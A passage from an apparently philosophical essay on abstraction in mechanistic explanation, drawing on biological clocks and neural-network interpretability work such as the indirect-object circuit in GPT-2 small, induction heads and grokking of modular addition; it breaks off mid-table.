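Stinson (2017), in *Back to the cradle*, thinks that critics who find no place for abstraction in the 2000 paper misread it. She attributes this common misconception partly to neglect of the paper's remarks on schemas. Following a comment by Machamer, she traces the inspiration for schemas to the psychologist Jean Piaget. In Piaget's theory, a child's schemata contain what the child knows and serve as templates for new experiences. Mechanism schemas likewise summarize known mechanisms and supply hypotheses about unknown ones,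 as the feedback schema did when biologists began to study new clocks.

Stinson also argues that schemas explain. If an explanation should identify the factors that make a real difference, and some of those factors are coarse, then a schema that includes them is part of the explanation, though it may need finer details to be adequate. In Goodwin's loop, for example, inhibition makes a difference, because the loop could not sustain a rhythm if z increased production instead. A biologist who cites inhibition has given part of the reason for the rhythm, but not enough to distinguish the first row of the table from the third.

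### Only the relevant details

Craver and Kaplan gave a fuller reply to the critics in *Are More Details Better?*, where they restrict the demand for completeness to relevant details. They treat what needs explaining as a contrast: why one thing happens rather than another. The complete mechanism for a contrast contains all and only the factors that make a difference to it. Adding a relevant factor improves a model as an explanation, but adding an irrelevant one doesn't. Leaving out relevant factors may make a model easier to teach or calculate with, but Craver and Kaplan don't count these advantages as explanatory.

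Which details of Goodwin's loop an explanation needs depends on the contrast being explained. Explaining why the loop oscillates instead of settling requires the inhibition, n, k and the number of steps. Explaining why a cycle takes about 7 units of time instead of 14 mainly requires k, because halving k roughly doubles the period, while n hardly affects it. Neither explanation needs the colour of the fly's eyes or the weight of the protein, unless the weight affects one of these quantities. The same schema can therefore be adequate for one question and inadequate for another, so we can't judge whether a description is too abstract until we know what it is meant to explain.

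The restriction may exclude less detail than it seems to. Suppose a mutation changes one amino acid in the inhibitor and lowers n from 10 to 4. The rhythm stops, so that amino acid made a difference, as did the atoms in it. Critics worry that the demand for relevant detail therefore extends to ever lower levels without limit. One possible reply is that the amino acid matters only through n, so a model that includes n already accounts for it. But this reply works only after someone has found a quantity like n that sums up the effects of all the lower-level details, and for many real cells nobody has found one.

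Another objection concerns idealization. Molecular biologists often deliberately misdescribe relevant factors, which is awkward for the view that an explanation must get those factors right. For example, the model of Goodwin's loop assumes equal breakdown rates, although the actual rates affect how large S must be. *Revisiting abstraction and idealization* (2022) argues against the charge that mechanists cannot account for this practice. The charge looks weak for Goodwin's loop, because the effect of the false assumption is known exactly. It is harder to dismiss when modellers idealize a factor and cannot calculate what difference that makes.

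### Organization without specifics

Levy and Bechtel argued in 2013 that abstraction can improve an explanation, not just simplify it. On their view, some of what a mechanism does depends on how its parts are connected, and a description that leaves out the details of the parts can show which connections are responsible.

Bechtel's history of the mammalian clock gives an example of extra detail making it harder to see why a mechanism works. By 2005, biologists had found many more components than the fly's original loop contained, arranged in several interlocking loops. Computational models of such a mechanism need dozens or even hundreds of equations. These models supported the claim that the mechanism could keep oscillating, but researchers still didn't see why it did. Some tried disabling parts of the models to find the loop that drove the rest, but different modellers reached opposite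 conclusions. Hiroki Ueda and colleagues instead redrew the mechanism around three kinds of DNA site where clock proteins bind. The new diagram showed two patterns of connection that researchers already knew could produce lasting oscillations.

Goodwin's loop shows that the connections alone may not determine whether a system produces a rhythm. The number of steps is part of the organization, and it matters because two steps can't produce a rhythm. But the first three loops in the table have the same connections, and only one of them oscillates. Similarly, most of the lobster circuits that Prinz and colleagues simulated failed to produce a proper rhythm, although they all had the same wiring diagram. Levy and Bechtel's point therefore holds for features that depend on the connections, and researchers have to establish which features those are.

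Worth Boone and Gualtiero Piccinini went further in 2016 and argued that abstraction is part of mechanistic explanation itself. A component has many powers, and an explanation includes only those that contribute to the phenomenon. Instances of a general phenomenon also differ, so an explanation that covers all of them has to leave out what varies. Even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation is therefore abstract, and a schema isn't a poor substitute for it.

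On this view, the best explanation of why three-step loops oscillate would be a schema such as "a product inhibits its own production through three steps, and a 1 percent rise in the product cuts production by more than 8 percent". It would leave out n = 10 and k = 0.5, since other values work too. The schema mentions no protein or gene, but it is enough to determine whether any loop that fits Goodwin's equations has a rhythm. The vaguer schema is also much more abstract than a full description of a cell, but it leaves out the sensitivity, on which the rhythm depends.

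### Showing that details make no difference

Robert Batterman and Collin Rice argued in 2014 that some models explain in a different way. Their main example is a crude model of a fluid, in which particles hop between points on a grid and collide according to simple rules. On a large scale the particles flow much as real fluids do, although no real fluid is built that way. Batterman and Rice think that explaining this requires showing why the other details of real fluids are irrelevant, as well as citing the features the model shares with them. Physicists show this by repeatedly averaging over small-scale differences until many unlike systems turn out to behave alike. Batterman and Rice apply the same idea to a model of why many species produce about as many sons as daughters.

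*Modeling Multiscale Patterns* develops this position by arguing that modellers often build the simplest model in the same universality class as the real systems, rather than trying to represent a mechanism those systems share. A universality class is a set of systems that behave alike despite large physical differences. Its members may have almost nothing in common inside, so "universality" has a different meaning here than in the universality hypothesis about neural networks, which is the hypothesis that networks are alike inside.

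Arthur Winfree's work on fruit flies is a related case from biology, although it involves no averaging. Bechtel describes how Winfree studied the way light resets the flies' clock before anyone had worked out the mechanism. After a short pulse of light, flies that were at different hours of their cycle are still spread around the whole cycle. After a long pulse, they all end up in roughly the same part of it. If one takes flies at each hour in turn, once round the clock, and notes the hour to which a short pulse shifts them, the new hour also goes round the clock once. With long pulses, the new hour varies but returns to its starting point after going round zero times. The number of times must be whole, so it cannot change gradually from one to zero as the pulses get longer. Some pulse of intermediate length, given at a particular hour, must therefore leave the clock with no definite hour.

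Winfree then looked for that pulse. His data pointed to about 50 seconds of light, 6.8 hours after the flies had entered darkness. Flies given pulses near those values emerged from their pupae at all hours of the day. The argument applies to any clock that light can reset in both ways, whatever the clock is made of. Bechtel counts the argument as an explanation because it shows why such a pulse must exist. A philosopher who thinks that only causes or mechanisms explain would call it a successful prediction. Both can agree that it doesn't explain how the light stops the clock's proteins from oscillating.

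Requiring proof that details are irrelevant is useful even to someone who doubts that the proof is itself the explanation. In Goodwin's loop, a modeller can leave out the identity of the molecules, because loops with the same equations behave the same way, but can't leave out n, because loops with n = 10 and n = 4 behave differently. Anyone who had tried to show that n was irrelevant would have seen that "the product inhibits its own production" isn't enough to explain the rhythm.

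One critic of Batterman and Rice objects that their method can't by itself show why the remaining details are irrelevant or why such different systems share features. The critic also argues that a model can explain a phenomenon even if those questions go unanswered. The second point seems right for a single case. A biologist can explain why one loop oscillates by working through its equations, without knowing how many other loops would do the same. But to extend the explanation to other cells, the biologist needs to know which differences between cells can be ignored.

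### Generality, realism and precision

The ecologist Richard Levins had already argued in 1966 that modellers cannot maximize generality, realism and precision all at once. His reasons were largely practical. A fully realistic model of an ecosystem would have too many quantities to measure and equations that nobody could solve, and its results would mean little to anyone. Modellers therefore sacrifice one of the three, and Levins preferred to sacrifice precision.

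Descriptions of clocks illustrate the choice. A model of the fly's clock with measured rates for every reaction would be realistic and precise but cover only flies. Goodwin's equations are general and precise, but no cell matches them exactly. "The product inhibits its own production" is general and realistic, but it doesn't predict whether there will be a rhythm. Levins preferred this last kind of description, which here is the least useful of the three unless someone adds a little precision. Faster computers have also weakened his practical reasons since 1966, though they have not made it easier to measure rates inside a living cell.

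Levins also recommended comparing several models that simplify in different ways, and trusting the results they share. This helps to identify what is peculiar to Goodwin's loop. The threshold of 8 never gets lower when the breakdown rates differ, but it falls when steps are added. With four steps S has to exceed only 4, and with five steps about 2.9, so a five-step loop can oscillate even with n = 4. A limit on how fast the cell can break down the protein can also make oscillation easier. All the variants need enough delay and a sufficiently strong response to produce a rhythm. Finding n = 4 in a real cell therefore doesn't show that the loop can't oscillate.

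The history of evolutionary biology suggests that different choices about detail and idealization can support one another. Godfrey-Smith contrasts Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which describes many particular organisms and idealizes very little, with the work of the mathematical biologist R. A. Fisher, who reasoned about effectively infinite populations with very simple genetics. Each approach did things that the other could not have done.

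### The missing rule for choosing detail

Most of these positions assume that there is a right amount of detail for each question. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, objects that mechanists have no rule for finding it. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between such cells, when other neurotransmitters reach it. The textbook explanation describes channels opening, ions entering, a wave of voltage moving along the cell, and the release at the far end. She then builds three true but bad explanations of the same behaviour:

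- One includes a vibration of the membrane that always follows the arrival of neurotransmitters but has no effect on their release.
- One divides the cell into four large chunks, each of which changes the state of the next.
- One describes every atom.

All three describe organized parts that change in regular ways, so the basic idea of a mechanism doesn't exclude them. Requiring an explanation to cite causes rules out the first, if one has an account of causation. The second, which divides the cell into four chunks, is harder to exclude. Craver's test for a genuine component is that changing the part can change what the whole does, and activating the whole can change what the part does. The chunks pass this test because altering any quarter of the cell can affect the release, and exposing the cell to neurotransmitters changes what each quarter does. Requiring a part's relevant properties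 to remain stable as long as the whole works doesn't exclude the chunks either, because their properties do remain stable.

Machamer and colleagues let each field stop at whatever parts it finds unproblematic. Franklin-Hall replies that this only reports what scientists do, like defining a species as whatever taxonomists recognize as one. Many mechanists would exclude the third explanation by saying that one should explain a mechanism through its immediate components, and explain those components separately. But identifying the immediate components requires already being able to tell components from arbitrary chunks. Franklin-Hall also raises what she calls the stop problem. If opening the black box once improves an explanation, it is unclear why opening the next box should not improve it further. Someone who thinks the best explanation is always the most fundamental one can say that textbooks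 stop early because human minds are limited.

She concludes that the mechanists' account is incomplete rather than wrong. Craver and Kaplan's restriction to relevant details answers part of the objection, since the atoms' exact positions mostly make no difference to whether the cell releases its neurotransmitters. But the restriction doesn't obviously exclude the four chunks, which do make a difference.

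The choice of parts in Goodwin's loop can change whether the model oscillates. If a modeller treats the protein and the inhibitor as one substance with a single breakdown rate, the loop has only two steps and never oscillates, although "the product inhibits its own production" is still true of it. Working out both versions reveals the mistake, but that requires equations for the more detailed one. Biologists who have just found feedback in a new organism usually don't have those equations, so they have to measure how long the inhibition takes to act and how sharply production responds.

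## Finding circuits in single networks

Biologists who find feedback in a new organism have to take measurements before they can choose the right parts for a model. Measurement is easier in a neural network because researchers can read and change every number in it. They still have to choose the parts, and some philosophers doubt that those parts form a mechanism.

### Is a circuit a mechanism?

In 2000, Machamer and colleagues briefly mentioned computers, using the example of a biologist's algorithm that works out the order of amino acids in a protein from the order of bases in DNA. The algorithm represents the schema DNA → RNA → protein. When a computer runs it, the algorithm also becomes what they call "an actual mechanism of a very different kind", which switches voltages instead of making protein.

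A neural network running on a chip is also a mechanism in this sense, with transistors and wires as its parts. The parts of a circuit are at a higher level: they are attention heads or features. Rabiza (2024) argues in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that networks fit the definition at this level too. In an image classifier, the set-up conditions are the weights and an input image. The intermediate activities are sliding small filters across the image, replacing negative numbers with zero, and merging neighbouring values. The termination condition is a probability for each class of object. The network does the same thing every time it receives the same image, so it is more regular than a cell.

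The entities are harder to defend. Rabiza concedes that it may be unclear how the structures in a network qualify as entities, and assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of hardware components. But computers usually run a network by multiplying large tables of numbers, so no piece of the chip corresponds to a particular neuron. Someone who demands physical detail at every level of a mechanism would therefore reject circuits. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability by explanations that consist of real, physical entities, so anyone who accepts its definition has to show that attention heads and features are physical.

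Rabiza has two replies. The first is that the description of a network is a mechanism sketch, from which researchers deliberately omit the physical details. By the definitions of Machamer and colleagues it would be a schema, since engineers know how a chip multiplies numbers and leave this out for brevity. The second reply, from the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, is that purely mathematical computers count as functional mechanisms. For example, a Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The functions and organization of its parts explain what it computes, even if nobody builds one.

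These replies seem sufficient for explaining a network's output. The hardware rarely makes a difference to which word a model predicts, so an explanation of the prediction can omit it. Rabiza notes an exception when a slow or unsuitable chip disrupts the computation, as might happen in a self-driving car.

Rabiza's own case rests more on a method that philosophers have described in biology than on definitions. Researchers decompose a system into parts and operations, localize each operation in a part, and sometimes recompose the parts into a working model. In 2021 Nick Cammarata and colleagues applied all three steps to the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They sorted the neurons in the network's first five layers into families and traced the connections between them. Neurons that respond to simple edges feed into detectors for rough lines, which feed into detectors for lines and slight curves,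 which feed into the curve detectors. The team then set the weights of an empty network by hand to match this account. The resulting curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did.

This reconstruction resembles the vesicles that Racker and Stoeckenius built from a proton pump and ATP synthase. In both cases the researchers knew what they had put in, so an unknown component could not have produced the result. However, the reconstruction covered only a family of ten neurons in a network of 22 layers. Rabiza accepts that in larger networks each part may depend so heavily on many others that researchers can explain only small, local mechanisms.

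### Darden's strategies for discovering mechanisms

Darden describes three strategies for discovering a mechanism. They are part of the "compiled hindsight" she drew from the history of biology, and she doesn't claim that the scientists in her examples consciously followed them.

In schema instantiation, a scientist starts from an abstract schema and makes it more specific step by step. Darden's example is the selection schema, in which variants arise, face a challenge, and benefit unequally. Filling in this schema with finches, hard seeds and a drought gives a mechanism that produces stout beaks in the Galapagos. The strategy can mislead, as it did when biochemists applied their general reaction schema, which had no place for RNA, to protein synthesis.

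Modular subassembly means building a hypothesis from known kinds of components, such as receptors, enzymes and repressors. Darden thinks this works well in biology because evolution often copies existing parts and edits them. Researchers can also use a newly discovered component to form new hypotheses, but these may be wrong, as some based on reverse transcriptase were.

In forward chaining, a scientist reasons from one stage of a mechanism to the next, and in backward chaining, to the previous one. Watson and Crick reasoned forward in 1953 that, because each base in DNA pairs with only one other, each strand can serve as a template for a new partner if the two separate. Zamecnik and Hoagland reasoned backward from the finished protein. Strong bonds hold its amino acids together, and making such bonds takes energy, so the previous step had to involve a high-energy form of the amino acids.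 They isolated that form and found, to their surprise, that it was attached to RNA.

Chaining requires the least prior knowledge. Darden points out that a scientist can use it without a suitable schema or familiar modules, as long as they know something about one stage. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend such strategies to neural network researchers, partly to help them understand the methods they already use. Published work on circuits contains close counterparts of all three strategies.

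### Tracing a circuit back from the output

The best-known example of backward chaining in a network concerns the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A competent reader continues with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, investigated how GPT-2 small does this. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, by an average of 3.56 points. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7 percent for the same model and task, presumably because it used different prompts or counted success differently.)

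A person could solve the task by listing the names in the sentence, removing any name that occurs twice, and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found that the model does something similar with 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

They began at the output. A head can affect the next word directly or through later heads, and ordinary patching mixes the two effects, so they developed path patching. They ran the model on a sentence like the one about Mary and John, but gave one head the output it would have had if the sentence contained three unrelated names. They let this change reach only the component they were studying, without passing through other heads. If the lead of "Mary" over "John" shrank, the head was important to that component.

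GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so Wang and colleagues could test each one. Three heads in the later layers strongly raised the lead. At the last word of the sentence, these heads gave 59 percent of their attention to the indirect object on average, and they seemed to copy whatever they attended to. To check this, the team simulated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name ranked among the head's top five words in over 95 percent of cases, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head. The team called the three heads name movers. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to.

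Wang and colleagues next looked for what directs the name movers to "Mary". They found four heads in earlier layers that affect the name movers' queries, which determine where the name movers attend. When they patched these four heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John". The four heads mostly attend to the second "John", but their output includes the position of the first, so a still earlier component must have supplied that position. The team traced it to two more classes of head that operate at the second "John", one attending to the first "John" and the other to the word after it.

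| Class of head | Where it works | What it attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | The first "John" | Records at "went" that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | The second "John" | The first "John" | Records that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | The second "John" | "went" | Supplies the same information by another route |
| S-inhibition | The final "to" | The second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
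| Name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | The final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | The final "to" | Varies from head to head | Copies the name if the name movers are disabled |

The duplicate token and induction heads pass on a name's position more than the name itself. When Wang and colleagues gave these heads the outputs they would have had with the names in other positions, the correct name's lead fell at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they used outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions, it fell less than 8 percent as much.

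Zamecnik and Hoagland also worked backward, looking at each step for what must have come just before. They had to guess at the earlier substance and then isolate it from rat liver, whereas Wang and colleagues could test every head at each step. Both groups found something they had not been looking for. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the lead dropped by only 5 percent because other heads, which normally do little such copying, took over. The team suspected that this resulted from training, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test the idea.

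Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit relies on only one name occurring twice, so repeating both names should confuse it. When they inserted a sentence between the trip to the store and the gift saying that Mary had a good day, the model preferred "John" in 23 percent of cases, up from 0.7 percent. In a control where the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent. They admit that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit. They also noticed that when both names were repeated, the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well, which their account does not cover.

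The circuit reproduces 87 percent of the full model's lead on the original task, but parts of it are still a sketch. Wang and colleagues did not study the MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Disabling most of the MLPs one at a time does not make the model fail, but disabling all those after the first layer does. The team also removed the same heads from the circuit and the model and compared the results. These matched for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a deliberate search found sets for which they differed by up to 3.09 points, almost as much as the original lead. The 26 heads have 67 million possible subsets, too many to check them all this way.

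### Looking for a known pattern

Researchers had described the induction heads in this circuit before, in smaller models. An induction head helps a model to continue a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Suppose a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later contains "Marie" again. The usual mechanism, which *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) sets out, has two steps:

1. A previous token head in an earlier layer attends from "Curie" to the word before it, and adds a record of "Marie" to the information stored at "Curie".
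2. At the second "Marie", the induction head's query looks for a position whose record shows that "Marie" came just before. It matches "Curie", so the head attends there and copies "Curie" into the prediction.

One layer of attention is not enough. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the word to be copied and the later repetition initially share no information. The position of "Curie" contains only that word and its place in the text, so an earlier head must first connect it to "Marie". This reasoning is forward chaining, since it starts from what each position initially contains and works out what has to happen next.

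*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) includes a test by Adam Scherlis of how well this description fits real heads in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced each head's attention with an idealized version and compared the result with disabling the head. An idealized previous token head, which attended only to the preceding word, recovered 99 percent of the performance lost by disabling the real one. The idealized induction head recovered only about 65 percent. Allowing it to match two preceding words as well as one recovered another 10 percent, which still left about a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

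The schema can also be filled in more than one way. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a version with a duplicate token head instead of a previous token head. At the second "Marie", this head finds the first "Marie" and records its position. The induction head then uses the position to find the word that follows. Both versions need two layers and predict "Curie", but they pass different information to the induction head. So if disabling the previous token heads has no effect, the model may still have an induction mechanism.

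Once researchers knew the pattern, they could look for it directly, which is schema instantiation. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens. Random text has no grammar or meaning to help the model, so a head that attends to the right token when the sequence repeats is probably an induction head. Two heads in their circuit passed this test and also copied the token. They then searched for the previous token heads that the schema requires and found two. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines one such pair from the circuit, a previous token head in layer 4 and an induction head in layer 5.

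The same search works in models of a different design. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a model in which the keys and values of each layer come from a shared, compressed summary. The study used 50 short stories to score how closely each of the model's 192 attention heads matched known attention patterns. Five heads fitted the induction pattern, all in layer 12, and heads that attend to the previous token appeared earlier, in layers 1 to 5, as the schema predicts. Finding all five induction heads in a single layer was unexpected, and the study hypothesises that the compression favours this arrangement.

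Researchers can also use the schema as a guide and adapt it to fit the network they are studying. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning* (2024) studied a small network that finds paths through tree diagrams. One of the network's heads works like an induction head in reverse. It starts at the goal and attends to the step that leads there, and later layers seem to repeat this to work back up the tree.

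Searches like these can only find heads that resemble the pattern, and a matching head may have a different role. In the circuit for "Mary" and "John", the induction heads attend to the word after the first "John", as the schema predicts, but their output supplies a position to the S-inhibition heads instead of making the model repeat that word. Biologists studying the mouse clock similarly recognized CRY from flies and at first assigned it the wrong function.

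Labels for heads can also be imprecise. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head that earlier researchers had classed as a previous token head in another small model, Pythia-160M. Over 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. The label's accuracy depends on whether it is supposed to describe the head on one task or in general.

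### Reusing heads in another task

If a network used a separate circuit for every task, a complete set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the network itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this possibility with a task that looks unrelated to the name task. The model reads that there is a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and must give the colour of the pencil. They suspected that both tasks require finding a repeated word and then copying one of several options. GPT-2 small does poorly on the colour task, so they used the larger GPT-2 medium, after first confirming that it solves the name task with the same classes of head.

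Merullo and colleagues compared the most important 2 percent of heads for the two tasks. Of the 32 different heads in the two sets, 25 (78 percent) belong to both. Four others (three inhibition heads and a negative mover) matter only for the names, and the last three matter only for the colours. These three, which they called content gatherers, collect information from the question, such as which object it asks about, and direct the mover heads to the right colour. When the researchers stopped these three heads from attending to the question, accuracy fell from about 50 percent to 35 percent, roughly what guessing among three colours would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

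The same parts therefore serve two mechanisms with one important difference:

- **Names:** a repeated word → a signal about where not to look → copying
- **Colours:** a repeated word → a signal about where to look → copying

A schema that covers both tasks has to leave out whether the signal is positive or negative. It specifies only that the model detects a repetition and uses it to choose what to copy.

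Merullo and colleagues also used the circuit for names to correct errors in the task about colours. The three inhibition heads were active in the colour task, but they spread their attention over all the colours, and replacing their output slightly improved the result. When the researchers forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose from 49.6 to 93.7 percent, without any new mistakes. The mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the account of the name task predicts.

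The experiment shows that the later heads respond to the inhibition signal in both tasks, as one would expect of a reusable module. It does not show that the model could have solved the task with a small repair. To make the heads attend to the wrong colours, the researchers had to know which colours were wrong, so they supplied much of the answer themselves.

This is close to modular subassembly, since Merullo and colleagues took known parts of one mechanism and hypothesized that another contained them. Such a hypothesis can fail. They point out that a circuit researchers had found for comparing numbers in GPT-2 small shares essentially no heads with the circuit for names. The 78 percent figure also depends on their threshold for counting a head as important, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

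### An open system with unknown parts

Interpretability researchers can control their experiments more precisely than biologists can. They can run a network twice on the same sentence, changing one number in the second run, and attribute any difference to that change. A biologist who blocks a protein with a drug may also affect other proteins, and cannot repeat the experiment on the same cell in exactly the same state.

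But Darden's strategies assume that scientists already recognize the kinds of parts and activities they are looking for. Zamecnik and Hoagland did not know that RNA would be involved, but they knew what a molecule was and how one might react. Researchers studying neural networks still disagree about which units to use.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as part of a network's computational graph, a diagram of which calculation feeds into which. Its nodes can be components, such as attention heads, or features. Wang and colleagues used heads, and note that this makes their definition coarser than that of Olah and colleagues, whose nodes are features. Two researchers could therefore study the same behaviour in the same network and find different circuits without either making an error.

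One advantage of heads is that engineers designed them as separate units, but Williams and colleagues observe that neurons, weights and heads often don't match meaningful functions. Many researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express the first network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In an Anthropic study that Rabiza describes, a layer of 512 neurons yielded over 4,000 features, including ones for legal language and DNA sequences. People found these features much easier to interpret than the neurons.

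However, the researcher chooses how many features the autoencoder can use. With more of them, a feature may split into several narrower ones, and the method does not determine which number is right. Some researchers take this to mean that they have not yet found the network's true features. Williams and colleagues question whether a single true division of the network exists, since biologists work without one and choose the level that suits what they are studying. On this view, researchers should judge a division by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

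This is a sensible attitude to levels, but it doesn't solve Franklin-Hall's problem of the nerve cell cut into four chunks. Someone could also divide a network into four blocks of layers, intervene on each, and predict the effects fairly well. Choosing divisions for their usefulness may rule out the worst ones, but it leaves many others. A researcher who wants to know whether two networks share a mechanism needs to divide both in the same way.

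### Automated discovery

Much of the search for circuits is now automated. ACDC (2023) goes through a network's connections and removes those that make little difference to the result. Later methods are faster because they estimate each connection's importance. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package, includes six such algorithms. It tests them on the task about names in GPT-2 small, because researchers had already described that circuit head by head. This shows whether an algorithm finds the heads that people found, but the human account was incomplete.

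Explaining what the parts do is harder to automate. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on this task. The agents studied 84 small networks that other researchers had built to carry out particular programs, such as sorting or counting, so the correct explanations were already known. For each component, the agent examined its activity, proposed a hypothesis, and tested it by altering the component. If the test refuted the hypothesis, the agent tried another.

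| Model behind the agent | Correct type of role | Quality of description (0 to 1) | Correct account of the whole task | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The agents were better at choosing among five broad types of role than at describing exactly what a component did. The stronger models usually formed a reasonable initial hypothesis and more often went wrong in testing it, because they planned experiments poorly, wrote faulty code, or failed to reach a conclusion. The circuits were also small, averaging about two components. In a more realistic trial, on a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained eight of ten components. Stronger models have come out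 since, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now.

Haklay and colleagues tested an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 on six circuits that people had already explained, including those for names and colours. The agent made about 14 calls to its experimental tools for each component. Its explanations were competitive with the published ones, but so were those the same model gave in a single response to a fixed set of results. Letting the agent design its own experiments did not consistently improve its explanations.

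They also found evidence that the model had memorized at least one of the published circuits, so the agent may have agreed with the human account only because it had read it. Khan and colleagues left the circuit for names out of their benchmark for this reason. Haklay and colleagues concluded that the agent was right in some cases where it disagreed with the published account. They suggest a check that needs no human answers, which tests whether components with the same supposed function can replace one another.

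Most automated methods find the important components first and interpret them afterwards. *S^3martCirc* (2026) argues that the two tasks depend on each other, and its method alternates between them. Wang and colleagues had worked in a similar way by hand, using each class of head they identified to decide where to look next. Their analysis of one task in one network took a team of researchers a long time, and automation makes it practical to repeat such an analysis on many tasks and networks. But a program that searches only among attention heads cannot show that heads were the wrong parts, however fast it is.

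### One network as a model organism

Wang and colleagues compare their work to research on model organisms in biology. They expect a detailed study of one task in one network to reveal phenomena that occur more widely. Convenience influenced their choice of task and network, as it did biologists' choice of the squid's giant axon. They wanted a task with a simple solution that people could understand, and GPT-2 small was already far smaller than the leading models in 2022.

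Studying one network is enough to show that a mechanism is possible. GPT-2 small, for example, learned to pass on the position of a name instead of the name itself. One case can also refute a general assumption. The discovery of the backup heads showed that a component can be important even if the network still works without it. Finally, a single well-described case gives researchers a schema and a set of tests to try in other networks, as the induction heads did.

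The scope of the circuit is uncertain even within GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues established it for sentences from 15 templates, and their account did not cover the model's behavior when "Mary" was mentioned a second time, although human readers would call this the same task. The circuit can explain how the model handles the original sentences without explaining how it identifies indirect objects in general.

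Hu and colleagues point out that researchers also need evidence from outside interpretability to draw conclusions from a model's mechanisms about anything beyond models, such as human language. Even between GPT-2 small and the larger GPT-2 medium, one head's role changed unexpectedly. Merullo and colleagues found the same classes of head in both models, so the schema correctly indicated what to look for. But the negative mover lowers the score of the right name in the small model and the score of the wrong name in the medium model, where it has a larger effect on the answer than any other head.

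## Training small networks on one task many times

OpenAI trained GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium once each, so comparing them cannot show whether the negative mover's role differs because of the models' size or by chance. To separate the effects of design from chance, researchers train many small networks on the same task, varying only the random starting weights, which are set by a number called the seed, or one feature of the design. They then work out how each network solves the task and compare the results. Biologists can rarely do this. For example, they cannot rerun evolution to test Beatty's argument that it might not have produced the Krebs cycle.

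The most popular task is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. On a clock numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols and has to learn how they relate. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 questions, so researchers can check every answer.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers on 30 percent of these questions and tested them on the rest. The networks soon memorized the training questions but did badly on the others. They began to answer nearly all the others correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. It depended on weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights during training, or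 on a similar constraint. Because the networks could answer questions they had not been trained on, they must have learned more than a list of answers.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers on a circle. Take a whole number k, called the frequency, and let w = 360° × k/113. The number a then lies at the angle wa, and the network stores it as two coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers means adding their angles, which the network can do by multiplying coordinates:

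- cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
- sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so the angle is a whole number of turns.

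On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30°. For 10 + 3, the answer 1 gets cos(360°) = 1, the answer 2 gets cos(330°) = 0.87, the answer 4 gets cos(270°) = 0, and the answer 7 gets cos(180°) = −1. The right answer wins, but its neighbours are close behind. With 113 numbers the runners-up score 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. The networks solve this by adding the scores from several circles with different frequencies. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied had five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Three of them are enough to show the effect:

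| Distance of c from the right answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
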